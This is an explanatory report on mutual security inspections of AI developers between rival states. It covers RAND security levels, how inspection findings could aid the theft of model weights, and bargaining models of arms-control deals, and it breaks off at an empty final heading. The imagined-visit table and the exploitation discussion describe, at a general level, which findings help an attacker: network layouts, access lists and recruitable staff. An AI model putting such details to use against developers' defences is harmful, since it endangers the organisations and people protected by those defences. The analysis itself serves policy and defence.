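# Reciprocal security inspection of AI developers when one state can exploit the findings better than the other

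## What is reciprocal security inspection of AI developers?

In reciprocal security inspection, each of two states lets the other check how well its AI developers guard themselves against theft and sabotage. Inspectors from each side would visit the other's companies and data centres, examine the doors, networks, software and staff rules, and report whether the protection meets a level that both governments have agreed. The most likely pair is the United States and China, where most of the leading AI development takes place. Access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the other side can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. The problem is worse when one state has much better hackers and spies than the other.

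No state inspects a rival's AI developers today. The May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi produced an AI dialogue, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts among the summit's most important results, but the dialogue has not led to such inspections. Only a small body of proposals exists, and most of them deal with counting chips and checking what the chips do rather than inspecting developers.

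### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because producing them takes expensive data, algorithms and computing. The computing cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

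Model weights run to terabytes, so a copy takes time to move and somebody may notice. The theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind a model, is harder to detect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these insights sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A stolen method could also save a rival years of work. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing that a language model needed for a given performance.

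### Why a treaty would reach into a company's security

A government already has its own reasons to want its developers' weights kept safe, so why would a rival need a treaty clause about protecting those weights?

States would inspect the security of each other's AI developers mainly because a stolen model escapes any limit they have agreed. If they cap the size of training runs, inspectors who monitor the cap perfectly will still miss a theft, because copying weights involves no training. The thief, which could be the other party, a third state or a criminal group, gets the model without having to train it. If the parties instead agree that certain models may run only with certain safeguards, someone has to know where every copy is running. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat that knowledge as one of two conditions for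 verifying anything about how a model is used. The other is that the agreed oversight applies to every known copy. They think the most promising approach is to confine the weights to a small number of monitored places and secure them there.

Developers might not do enough about security on their own. RAND doubts that they will adopt the most costly protections unless someone outside the companies asks for them. A leak could harm people far beyond the firm, including people in the other signatory state.

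Good security can also make a treaty less necessary, at least for the side that is ahead. Scher and Thiergart grant that if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights, it could govern frontier AI development for a while through domestic law alone. China would presumably object to that arrangement.

### Checking security and checking compute

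"Compute" means processing power and the machines that supply it. Compute verification checks what those machines are doing, including whether a state has trained a large model without declaring it or built a data centre that it never registered. Security inspection checks whether an attacker could get into a developer's systems or an insider could smuggle something out.

Security inspection and compute verification need quite different evidence. Much compute verification works from a distance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods, five of which need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing (satellite images, for example), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Of these five, only whistleblowers could show whether a company keeps proper control of its passwords. Without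 a whistleblower, a state has to send someone inside or rely on a spy.

An inspector who wants to vouch for a developer's security has to look at nearly everything. RAND warns that heavy investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another, and that a single badly guarded extra copy of the weights can undo good protection of the rest. Inspecting compute use is hard in practice, but the logic is simpler. An inspector can add up the hours that a data centre's chips were available, subtract the hours that the operator can account for, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden training run.

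Definitions of security also differ in whom they guard against. RAND's report covers outside attackers and disloyal employees. Scher and Thiergart want the weights to be secure even against the state that hosts the data centre, which might order its own company to move a copy. A firm could do well by RAND's measures and still hand its weights to its own government on request, so an agreement would have to specify which kind of security it means.

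The two kinds of check can share hardware. Scher and Thiergart favour physical limits on the data flowing into and out of a group of chips, because chips behind such a limit cannot usefully join a training run spread over many sites. RAND also recommends limits on outgoing data, so that nobody can extract the weights at a useful speed. The same cable might serve both purposes, though the limits in the two reports are meant to address different threats.

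### What existing proposals ask inspectors to check

The proposals contain little detail on security. Wasil and colleagues list seven things for inspectors to examine in a data centre. Six concern chips, computing power and training records, and the seventh is "Verifying implementation of required security protocols." They do not specify which protocols, or how an inspector would test them. For visits to developers, they add code reviews, an assessment of safety culture and "security concerns", and interviews in which key staff can raise security-related worries. The brevity is understandable because the survey is concerned with detecting only two violations, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres.

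Scher and Thiergart go further and include a rule that model weights must stay in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a small number of others. This is in addition to their three main goals, which are locating compute, confirming that known compute is not running a large training job, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. They rate the rule's feasibility as medium, with one to five years of work to do. The security would have to be internationally verifiable, probably under continuous monitoring, and they suggest international collaboration on it so that the host country cannot cheat. They also advise states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, since inspections on a shared site could reveal more than either side intended.

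A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more ambitious plan, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training) and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access. The coalition would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to detect research on forbidden topics. The main text sets no standard for how well a developer must guard its weights, though it acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information. It also acknowledges that once a model exists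 that could do catastrophic harm just by running, limits on training are no longer enough, and states must also control the model's use by more invasive means. At that point, the security of existing weights would almost certainly become a major concern.

Any security clause would first need to be turned into a concrete claim that inspectors can check. "The weights are secure" is too vague, but inspectors could check the claim that "no more than twenty people can copy the weights", which comes from RAND. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses turning AI governance goals in general into checkable claims.

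### RAND's security levels

The usual standard is RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which rank a system by the attackers it can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state services. SL5 would stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, but RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Each level has a list of security measures, which includes all those from the levels below.

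Two documents from 2026 extend the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, rename the original levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and add five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for algorithmic secrets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, begins to turn the top level into detailed requirements. These are designed for an attacker comparable to a thousand experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on an attack. They include a network with no outside connection and, within it, isolated "weight enclaves" that may not extend beyond a single facility. The task force wants developers to have the option of this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

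Most developers seem to be well short of it. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She had to guess because the companies do not publish this information.

The scale is weakest as a basis for a treaty at its highest levels. RAND states that its measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop anyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An agreement between two major powers would mostly concern state operations, so its inspectors would be working at the levels where experts agree least.

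### One imagined visit

Suppose both states have promised SL4 for their most capable models, and inspectors visit a developer for three days. The requirements in the table come from RAND's lists for SL3 and SL4. The right-hand column is inference about what else the inspectors would learn while checking them.

| Where they look | What they must establish | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
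| Entrances | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints stand between public space and the servers | Floor plan, guard routines, camera positions |
| Network | The machines that hold the weights sit apart, with few links out and a hardware limit on outgoing data | Network layout, and which machines bridge the inside and the outside |
| Access rules | No more than 20 people can make copies of the weights | Who they are, and whose approval they need |
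| Monitoring | Software flags unusual traffic, and staff follow up the alerts | What raises no alarm, and where the decoy files sit |
| Software and suppliers | Critical fixes reach production systems within seven days | The products in use, who supplies them, and how long a known flaw stays open |
| Staff | People with access to the weights go through screening every six months | Working habits, grievances, who might be open to an approach |

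Most of the right-hand column is collateral information, meaning that an inspector does not need it to judge compliance. But without a method that hides the detail, the team probably could not avoid seeing it. For example, the simplest way to confirm that twenty people have a certain permission is to read the list of their names.

That list may be the most valuable thing in the building. The experts who took part in the RAND study of algorithmic insights rated human intelligence (information obtained from people) as a highly feasible threat from attackers at every skill level. Paperwork would also be sensitive. Under RAND's SL3, a developer should keep a register of identified security risks and hire an elite outside team to attack its systems with full access to design and code. An inspector would naturally ask for the register and the team's findings, as the best available evidence that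 the company looks for its own faults, but together they would come close to a guide to breaking in.

Escorts and a ban on electronic devices would keep a visiting inspector from taking the model weights, which are terabytes in size and can't be memorised, but the inspector could still memorise a network diagram or twenty names.

SL4 also complicates the visit itself. At that level, RAND treats details of the system protecting the weights as sensitive and bars third parties from the weights and the protected area around them. Read literally, this means a developer that lets foreign inspectors into the area no longer meets the level they came to confirm. There is some room for exceptions, since RAND wants outside teams to test the defences, and Thiergart and colleagues require their highest clearance only for people who enter the protected rooms unescorted. But a company chooses its own testers,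 and it would have much less say over a delegation that a rival government picked.

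## Why can equal access leave the two sides unequally exposed?

Suppose a treaty gives both inspection teams three days and access to the same kinds of rooms and documents. Each team goes home with a network diagram, a list of software products and twenty names. Each government's use of this material depends on its exploitation capacity, meaning its ability to use what inspectors learn for theft, sabotage, recruiting insiders or some other advantage. Equal access doesn't make the two intelligence services equally capable, so the state whose rival has the more capable service is more exposed.

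### From a visit to a theft

A finding does damage only after an inspector notices something, analysts work out how to use it, operators or recruiters act on it, and the state benefits from what they obtain. The two sides are nearly equal at the first step, but the gap between them usually widens over the later ones.

Observation is the most equal stage. Both sides can be expected to use it to gather intelligence, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted (Vaynman 2021, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*). Even here, preparation probably gives the stronger service a small edge. If its analysts have studied the developer for years, they can tell the inspectors which cabinet to look at.

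The gap widens when analysts combine what inspectors saw with other intelligence. Suppose an inspector notices the make of the device that guards the link between the inner and outer networks. A small intelligence service has learned only a product's name, but a large one may already hold intercepted emails from the supplier's engineers and passwords from an old breach, and has the staff to piece these together. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the same problem in compute monitoring, where even a narrow report on compliance could hint at a laboratory's development schedule once a rival combines it with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. Vaynman expects AI to make this worse. States used to have a fair idea of which details they needed to hide, but a state can no longer be sure which details are dangerous if its rival can use AI to combine fragments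 from many sources.

The next stage is carrying out the attack. RAND lists 38 ways to try to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Its expert scores put eight of them beyond criminal syndicates and less capable attackers but within reach of the leading state services. A finding that helps with one of those eight is of little use to a service that still could not carry out the attack.

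Stronger services also have tools ready. RAND cautions against judging an attack by its full price, such as $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser, because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them and pays far less for one more operation. Some services may hold a stock of zero-days, software flaws unknown to the vendor. Such a service can check whether it already has a flaw in the product the inspector saw, while a weaker service would have to start researching one.

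The gap between the two services is probably smallest in recruitment. Bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, all on RAND's list, are easier for a service that already has officers and front companies in the rival's territory. But the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers at every level could use human intelligence, so the weaker side would gain something from its visits too.

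### Measuring the gain

Exploitation gain is what a state gets from inspecting, for purposes other than verification, beyond what its services could have obtained without the inspection. A simple formula captures most of it:

**exploitation gain = (chance of success with the findings − chance of success without them) × value of the target**

"Success" could mean copying a particular model's weights within a year. The subtraction leaves out thefts that would have happened without the treaty. The figures below are invented, with the target's value set at 100 for everyone.

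| Inspecting state's service | Chance without findings | Chance with findings | Difference | Exploitation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 5 |
| Middling | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 30 |
| Very strong | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 10 |

The very strong service is the most likely to succeed at theft with or without an inspection. But the inspection adds only 10 percentage points to its chances, because it would probably have got in anyway, compared with 30 points for the middling service. A government that looks only at how good its rival's hackers are could therefore overestimate how much an inspection adds to the risk of theft.

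A service of middling skill would gain most, partly because a break-in usually takes several steps. Suppose it takes four, and a service has the same independent chance *p* of managing each, for an overall chance of *p*<sup>4</sup>. If a finding makes one step certain, the overall chance rises to *p*<sup>3</sup>, an improvement of *p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*). A service with a 30% chance at each step goes from about 1% to 3% overall, since it is still likely to fail at one of the other steps. At 75% per step, where the improvement is largest, it goes from 32% to 42%. At 95% it goes from 81% to 86%, because it was already likely to manage the step that the finding made certain.

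This calculation simplifies real break-ins, where one finding could remove several steps at once. A finding that removed three of the four steps would raise the 30% service's chance of success from about 1% to 30%. The name of an administrator willing to sell a copy of the weights might be such a finding, which is another reason to expect recruitment to benefit weak services.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) ties the severity of the transparency-security trade-off to how sensitive the information is, how much the inspection method reveals beyond what it needs to, and how useful unilateral monitoring (watching a rival without its consent) is. In the limiting case it describes, spying would already have revealed everything that inspectors might learn by accident, so there is no trade-off. Two states with similar developers and identical inspection rules might be alike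 on the first two factors but differ greatly in their ability to monitor unilaterally. The same inspection might then be nearly harmless to one state and damaging to the other.

According to Vaynman, a state's existing openness also affects the trade-off. If a country's companies already publish a good deal about how they work, inspectors may learn less that is new from visiting them than from visiting companies in a more secretive country.

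There is little public evidence on whether a starting chance of 80% is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that theft is hard, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

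There are also reasons to think that the strongest services start with a good chance of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, non-targeted techniques, so it did not cover a tailored operation by a leading service. Scher and Thiergart warn that security against the most capable states could take many years to build. None of this establishes a specific figure, and 80% could be much too high or much too low.

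If a treaty does lead developers to improve their security, each later inspection could become more useful to a spy. Better defences might cut the very strong service's chance of success from 80% to 20%, the figure in the middling row of the table. The developer would be much safer, since even with the findings the service's chance would be 50% instead of 90%. But the inspection would now add 30 points to the risk instead of 10.

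The formula also leaves out the cost of an operation and the risk of getting caught. RAND points out that even the most advanced states rarely carry out their best-resourced operations, presumably because the teams are scarce. If a finding cuts an operation from three years to three months, the service can move on to another target sooner, even if its chance of success has barely changed. So the 10 points in the table probably understate what a very strong service would gain. A careful estimate would compare the chances of success for a fixed budget and period.

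### What the target is worth

The table gives every target the same value, but two rivals' targets are unlikely to be equally valuable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that adversaries who stole model weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Such a theft would help a state that is behind much more than one that already has the better models.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the middling service works for the leading state, which values its rival's weights at 20, and the very strong service works for the trailing state, which values the leader's weights at 100. The leading state's exploitation gain is 30% of 20, or 6, and the trailing state's is 10% of 100, or 10. The middling service still gets three times as much help from its inspectors, but the trailing state gains more.

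Besides theft, the leading state could use inspection findings for sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives either to acquire the most advanced AI or to prevent rivals from getting it. If the prospect of sabotage raised the leading state's valuation from 20 to 40, with the same chances of success, that state would gain 12, again more than the other. The ranking depends heavily on these valuations, and each government would have to guess the other's.

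A state's supply of chips also affects how much it gains from a theft. Stolen weights are of limited use to a state that cannot run the model at scale, but a stolen method for training with less computing could be worth more to that state than to anyone else. The potential gain can also grow after the visit, because a finding collected while a developer's models were modest could help a thief steal a far more valuable one later. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, intend their top security level mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where a model's economic value would come increasingly from internal use.

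The inspected state might also lose more than the inspecting state gains. The formula omits the harm a leaked model could do, which might extend to people in the thief's own country.

### Why security inspection is the hard case

On-site inspections under the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly involved simple measurement, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). An inspector who counts missiles, for example, needs to report only a number. The inspector might also notice the guards' routine or an unfamiliar radar, but this information is collateral to the count, so the host can cover the radar and still let the inspector count the missiles.

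Hiding sensitive details does not help when the information that proves compliance is also what an enemy wants. Vaynman calls the trade-off "immutable" in such cases. Her example is an agreement that reveals the locations of military bases for monitoring and so gives the other side a list of targets.

Security inspectors have to find out which defences are weak, and an attacker wants the same information. A host that hides a weakness defeats the inspection. More detail makes a finding more useful to both the developer and the attacker. "This site fails SL4" helps neither very much, but "the monitoring software ignores traffic from the backup server" helps the developer fix the problem and the attacker exploit it.

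Even a pass reveals something, because confirming that a site meets SL3 and no more implies that a leading state service could probably get in. But a pass reveals much less than a failure. The evidence behind a pass, such as the names and the network diagram, is collateral information that a better method might hide. The compliance finding and the exploitable fact are identical only when the inspectors find something wrong.

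States have sometimes accepted a trade-off they could not change. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Satellites may explain part of this, since, as Vaynman observes, a base's location is hardly secret if it already appears in satellite images. In terms of the formula, the declaration barely changed the other side's chances. But satellite images can't show a badly configured access system at an AI developer, and the intelligence services most likely to know about it are those that have already broken in.

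Compute monitoring is an intermediate case. A large training cluster is a physical installation that uses a lot of power, but Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. Records that show whether a training run stayed below a limit could also show how quickly the state can mobilise its computing. Daley wants engineers to separate the compliance signal from such secrets, though he considers it conjecture that this can work against a state adversary. But the compliance signal is at least distinct from the building's security weaknesses, because inspectors cannot learn how to break in from a total of chip-hours.

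Iraq is a partial precedent for a government's fear that inspections will expose its defenses. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, Saddam Hussein continued to obstruct United Nations weapons inspectors because he worried that they would reveal information about his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. Those inspectors were looking for weapons, whereas inspectors at an AI developer would be examining its security directly.

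### How long findings stay useful

A finding that a software update is missing should lose most of its value within weeks if the developer keeps to RAND's seven-day limit for critical fixes. In the formula, installing the fix brings the chance with the findings back towards the chance without them. Systems where nobody installs it remain exposed, and RAND treats attacks on software that hasn't been updated as a separate method of attack.

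When a flaw is likely to be fixed soon, the intelligence service that can exploit it faster has the advantage. A service that already has a working tool can use the flaw on the day the inspectors return, while one that needs three months to build the tool will probably find the flaw closed. A few days may also be enough to install a foothold that could remain undiscovered long after the developer has fixed the flaw.

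Other findings stay useful for years. Thiergart and colleagues prioritised buildings, hardware and organisational capabilities in their draft because developers cannot add these on short notice. For the same reason, a developer cannot quickly change them after a rival has learned about them. If inspectors notice poor shielding around a server hall, the company may need a major rebuild to fix it. Security features in AI chips take years to develop, and a company may depend on the same suppliers for a long time.

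A developer can change a password in a minute, but replacing the twenty people who are allowed to copy the weights takes much longer, and anyone who leaves still remembers how things worked. Findings about people therefore stay useful for a long time. That probably narrows the gap between the two intelligence services, because the weaker one has time to buy tools or cultivate a source, but it also leaves both countries' developers more exposed.

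Some findings may become more valuable with age. Daley argues that a monitored state has to consider what its rival could infer from stored data with future analysis tools, as well as what it can infer today. Repeat visits add to the problem because each one replaces outdated findings and shows what the developer has changed since the previous one.

A state could probably share the general architecture of its developers' security with little harm, but inspectors would also see more sensitive details of a particular site, including the exceptions to the rules, the faults awaiting repair and the people with access. A sound design should survive disclosure, and developers shouldn't rely on secrecy to make up for a poor one. Cryptographers design ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything except the key. Thiergart and colleagues have published their design for the highest level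 of protection, and they point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the host computer's processor, rather than on the AI chip itself, to isolate memory. This reasoning applies less well to the details of a site, because a developer cannot replace its building or staff as easily as a cipher's owner can replace a compromised key. RAND, which favours more openness about security, accepts that AI companies hold some information that they cannot responsibly share. Disclosure would do the least harm to a developer with excellent defences, but few developers seem to have them.

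## Can a bargain hold when one side gains more from inspecting?

Bargaining theory suggests that two states can agree to inspections even if these help one side's spies more than the other's. In the main formal model of the problem, a deal is possible even if one state would gain four times as much as the other from exploiting what it sees, as long as their combined temptation to break the deal stays below a limit. The state with more to gain from exploitation must also get a larger share of the deal's benefits.

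The model comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019). Arming is expensive, and two rivals could save the money by agreeing now on whatever settlement their arms race would eventually produce. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely do this because inspectors would see too much. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect. They test their argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

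### One state arms and the other watches

State A monitors and state B might arm. They are dividing something both want, such as territory or influence, worth a total of 1 in each period. Both value the future less than the present, so a payoff one period away is worth δ times the same payoff today, where δ is below 1. All periods together are worth 1/(1 − δ).

In each period, A either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share. B decides whether to allow inspection, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. "Conflict" covers any costly response, including an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and an arms race. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in new weapons. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known at once and strengthens B's position in all later bargaining. After a failure, B can try again.

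Before the next period, A detects a failed attempt with probability τ. This probability is higher if B is open than if B is closed, in which case A has only unilateral monitoring. A never gets a false alarm.

Opening up to inspection also affects how each side would do in a conflict. A's prospects stay the same or improve, and B's stay the same or get worse, because inspectors might recruit sources or identify targets. The improvement in A's prospects corresponds to the exploitation gain but is narrower, because it includes only advantages in an open conflict.

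Without a deal, B arms and stays closed to inspectors. Both states in the model know that B will arm, so B has nothing to hide by staying closed. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that B keeps inspectors out only to avoid weakening itself in a conflict. A government that refuses inspectors may therefore be protecting itself rather than concealing a violation.

In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A promises B a larger share than it would otherwise offer. In a closed deal, A checks B's compliance using only its own satellites and spies. In an open deal, B also helps A check, for example by admitting inspectors or permitting overflights.

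### The least openness that deters cheating

According to Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2, a closed deal is possible if and only if

**δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ × (W − V) − k**

S is the surplus the two states save together by avoiding arming and conflict. W is what B could expect to get once it had the new weapons, and V is what B gets if A catches it cheating and the deal collapses. The left-hand side is the largest reward A could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

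In an invented example, δ is 0.9, so everything in dispute is worth 10 in total. A conflict today would be worth 4 to A and 3 to B, and would destroy the remaining 3. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.19 and has a 10% chance of success, which would raise B's prospects from 3 to 8. Without a deal, A would tolerate B's attempts, which would lower B's payoff by an expected total of 1, so a deal saves 1. B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3) − 0.19, or 0.26. The left-hand side reaches 0.26 when τ is about 0.21, so A has to detect at least about 21% of failed attempts in each period to deter B.

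Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher when B can arm quickly or when the new weapons would be decisive. It never reaches 100%, because B is strictly better off with the deal and so has something to lose.

If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see any cheating immediately and respond as it would have without a deal. Neither side would be militarily worse off for having signed, and both would save the cost of arming for as long as the deal lasted.

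### The most openness that is safe

Suppose A's spies would detect only 10% of failed attempts. A closed deal then fails. Inspectors could raise the figure to 30%, enough to deter B, but they would also improve A's prospects in a conflict, perhaps so much that A would rather attack than keep its side of the deal.

B has a way out too. It can send the inspectors home and then arm in plain view, which gives up secrecy but means that A can no longer strike while B is open. For an open deal, Proposition 3 therefore adds a second condition to the one on cheating. Slightly rearranged, it is

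**A's value from conflict while B is open + B's value from closing and then arming ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

With the numbers above, closing and arming is worth about 3.3 to B. The two states have 10 to share, so the deal can survive as long as conflict with inspectors in place is worth no more than about 6.7 to A. If the inspections raise the value of conflict to A from 4 to 5, the deal works. If they raise it to 7, the two states would need at least 10.3 between them to stay in the deal, which is more than they have.

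More openness usually improves both detection and A's military position, so there is a minimum level of openness that deters B from cheating and a maximum beyond which A would exploit what it sees. By Corollary 3, when unilateral monitoring is too weak for a closed deal, an open deal exists if and only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. If deterring B took 60% detection, but A would break the deal at any detection level above 40%, no level of inspection would suit both.

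A cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns, so B refuses to allow enough inspection for A to tell whether B is arming.

The gap between the minimum and the maximum depends partly on which other secrets are kept near whatever is being inspected. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies the model to limits on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), draws on related work by Vaynman and Volpe. Inspectors have to look more closely when a forbidden activity is harder to tell from a permitted one, and they will see more that has nothing to do with compliance when the technology is more tightly integrated with other things.

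Inspectors who only want to certify how much computing power a data centre contains could also learn about its hardware vulnerabilities and the types of security systems installed, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Security inspectors would have to examine those systems directly, so state A's prospects would probably improve quickly as state B opened its data centres, and the maximum safe level of openness could be low.

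### When both states inspect

So far, only B has been open to inspection. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and both inspect. Each state can then break a deal of mutual openness in several ways. It can refuse further inspection and start a conflict while the other side is still open. It can refuse inspection and arm, or otherwise go back to acting as it would without a deal. Or it can stay open and arm in secret, hoping that the inspectors miss it. A state's best alternative to complying is whichever of these options is worth most to it.

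A mutually open deal exists if and only if the two states' best alternatives add up to no more than the total value, 1/(1 − δ) (Proposition 6). This is because a state will break any deal that gives it less than its best alternative.

This example again uses δ = 0.9, so the total is 10, and conflict when both states are closed is still worth 4 to A and 3 to B. This time, conflict follows if there is no deal. Openness lets each state do better by striking first while the other is exposed. We assume that striking first is each state's best way to break the deal, so the other terms in each maximum are smaller. All the figures are invented.

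| What openness adds | A's best alternative | B's best alternative | Sum | Share A must receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for A, 0.5 for B | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 60% to 65% |
| 1.25 for each | 5.25 | 4.25 | 9.5 | 52.5% to 57.5% |
| 3.5 for A, 0.5 for B | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11 | No deal exists |

The sum can exceed 10 even though every conflict destroys value, because the two figures describe different conflicts. A would get 7.5 by attacking B while B is open to inspection, and B would get 3.5 by attacking A while A is open. These conflicts cannot both happen, but the deal has to give each state more than it would get by attacking.

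The first two rows have the same sum, so a deal is possible in both, even though A gains four times as much as B in one row and the same amount as B in the other. In this model, unequal gains alone do not block a deal, but they change how its benefits must be divided. A split of 55% to A and 45% to B would hold if the gains were equal. With unequal gains, A would get 5.5 from that split but 6 from breaking the deal, so the deal would collapse.

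B is the more exposed state in the first row, yet the most it can get from the treaty falls from 47.5% to 40%, because A needs a larger share to leave B's secrets alone. B still does better than the 30% it would get from conflict, but its government would have to defend a treaty that gives its rival more for being better at spying.

A large enough inequality can still prevent a deal. A conflict between closed states destroys 3 of the 10, and in this example a deal is possible only if the two exploitation gains add up to no more than that 3. In the last row, A's gain of 3.5 exceeds the limit by itself, so there would be no deal even if B gave up its entire gain. More generally, no mutually open deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either side, as shown in the appendix.

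A deal can also survive more inequality if the alternative is worse. Suppose both governments came to believe that a conflict would leave each of them 1 worse off than they had thought. In the last row, A's alternative would fall to 6.5 and B's to 2.5, and because these sum to 9, the deal would be possible again. *The Manhattan Trap*, which mainly argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, concludes that controls on superintelligence could succeed without an optimal trade-off between transparency and security. That is plausible if both governments share this bleak view of the race, but a government that expects to win would value its alternative much more highly.

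### Where AI security differs from arming

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state cheats by arming, which costs money but makes it stronger. If an AI security treaty requires only that weights be safe from outsiders, cheating means lax security, which makes the state's own developers easier to steal from. A government would still have some temptation to cheat, because strong security is expensive and slows researchers down, but it already has reasons to resist. Cheating may therefore be less attractive than in the model, and fairly light inspection might be enough to deter it.

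Arms control is a closer comparison if the treaty also requires model weights to be protected from the host government. A state that secretly copied a model out of its monitored data centre to run it without the agreed safeguards would gain a hidden capability, much like a state that builds a forbidden weapon. Deterring this would require closer inspection.

The assumption that inspectors never raise a false alarm is also doubtful here. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, but a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain because a state that complied might still be punished. Missile inspectors can also make mistakes, but both sides agree on what a missile is. At RAND's top security levels, experts disagree about what would stop a leading state service, so two honest inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same building.

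The model differs most from inspections of AI developers in how the inspecting state exploits what it learns. In the model, A exploits its knowledge by starting a conflict, which ends the deal, so A loses its share of the benefits. A state inspecting AI developers can secretly copy an AI system and continue inspecting under the same deal.

For the first row of the table, suppose the deal gives A 6.2 and B 3.8. If B catches A stealing, B stops admitting A's inspectors, and the conflict that follows is worth 4 to A, which is 2.2 less than the deal. If A has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss from stealing, discounted by one period, is about 0.2. A would gain from any theft worth more than that in a single period. A deal that easily deters open conflict could therefore still fail to deter secret theft.

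But theft need not end the deal. B gets 3.8 from complying and would get 3.5 from breaking the deal, so it would tolerate theft that reduced its payoff by up to 0.3 over the whole life of the deal, or 0.03 per period. States already live with a good deal of espionage, and they might sign an agreement expecting some more. However, B might not know how much it was losing, because advanced intrusions tend to go unnoticed for a long time.

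Ending inspections would also protect B less than it does in the model. Coe and Vaynman assume that the value of a conflict depends on whether B is open at the time, so B regains its old position by sending the inspectors home. But findings about buildings and people stay useful after the inspectors leave, so some of the damage from openness would outlast the treaty. A cautious government would count that against signing.

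The model also omits a possible benefit of inspection. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections cannot reveal anything that helps the inspected state, because it would already have published such information. This assumption fits security less well, because a rival has little reason to believe a developer's claim to have excellent defences until inspectors confirm it. The rival might then decide that an attack isn't worth the effort. Few developers seem to have such defences at present, so the effect is probably small.

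### Dividing benefits and knowing the gains

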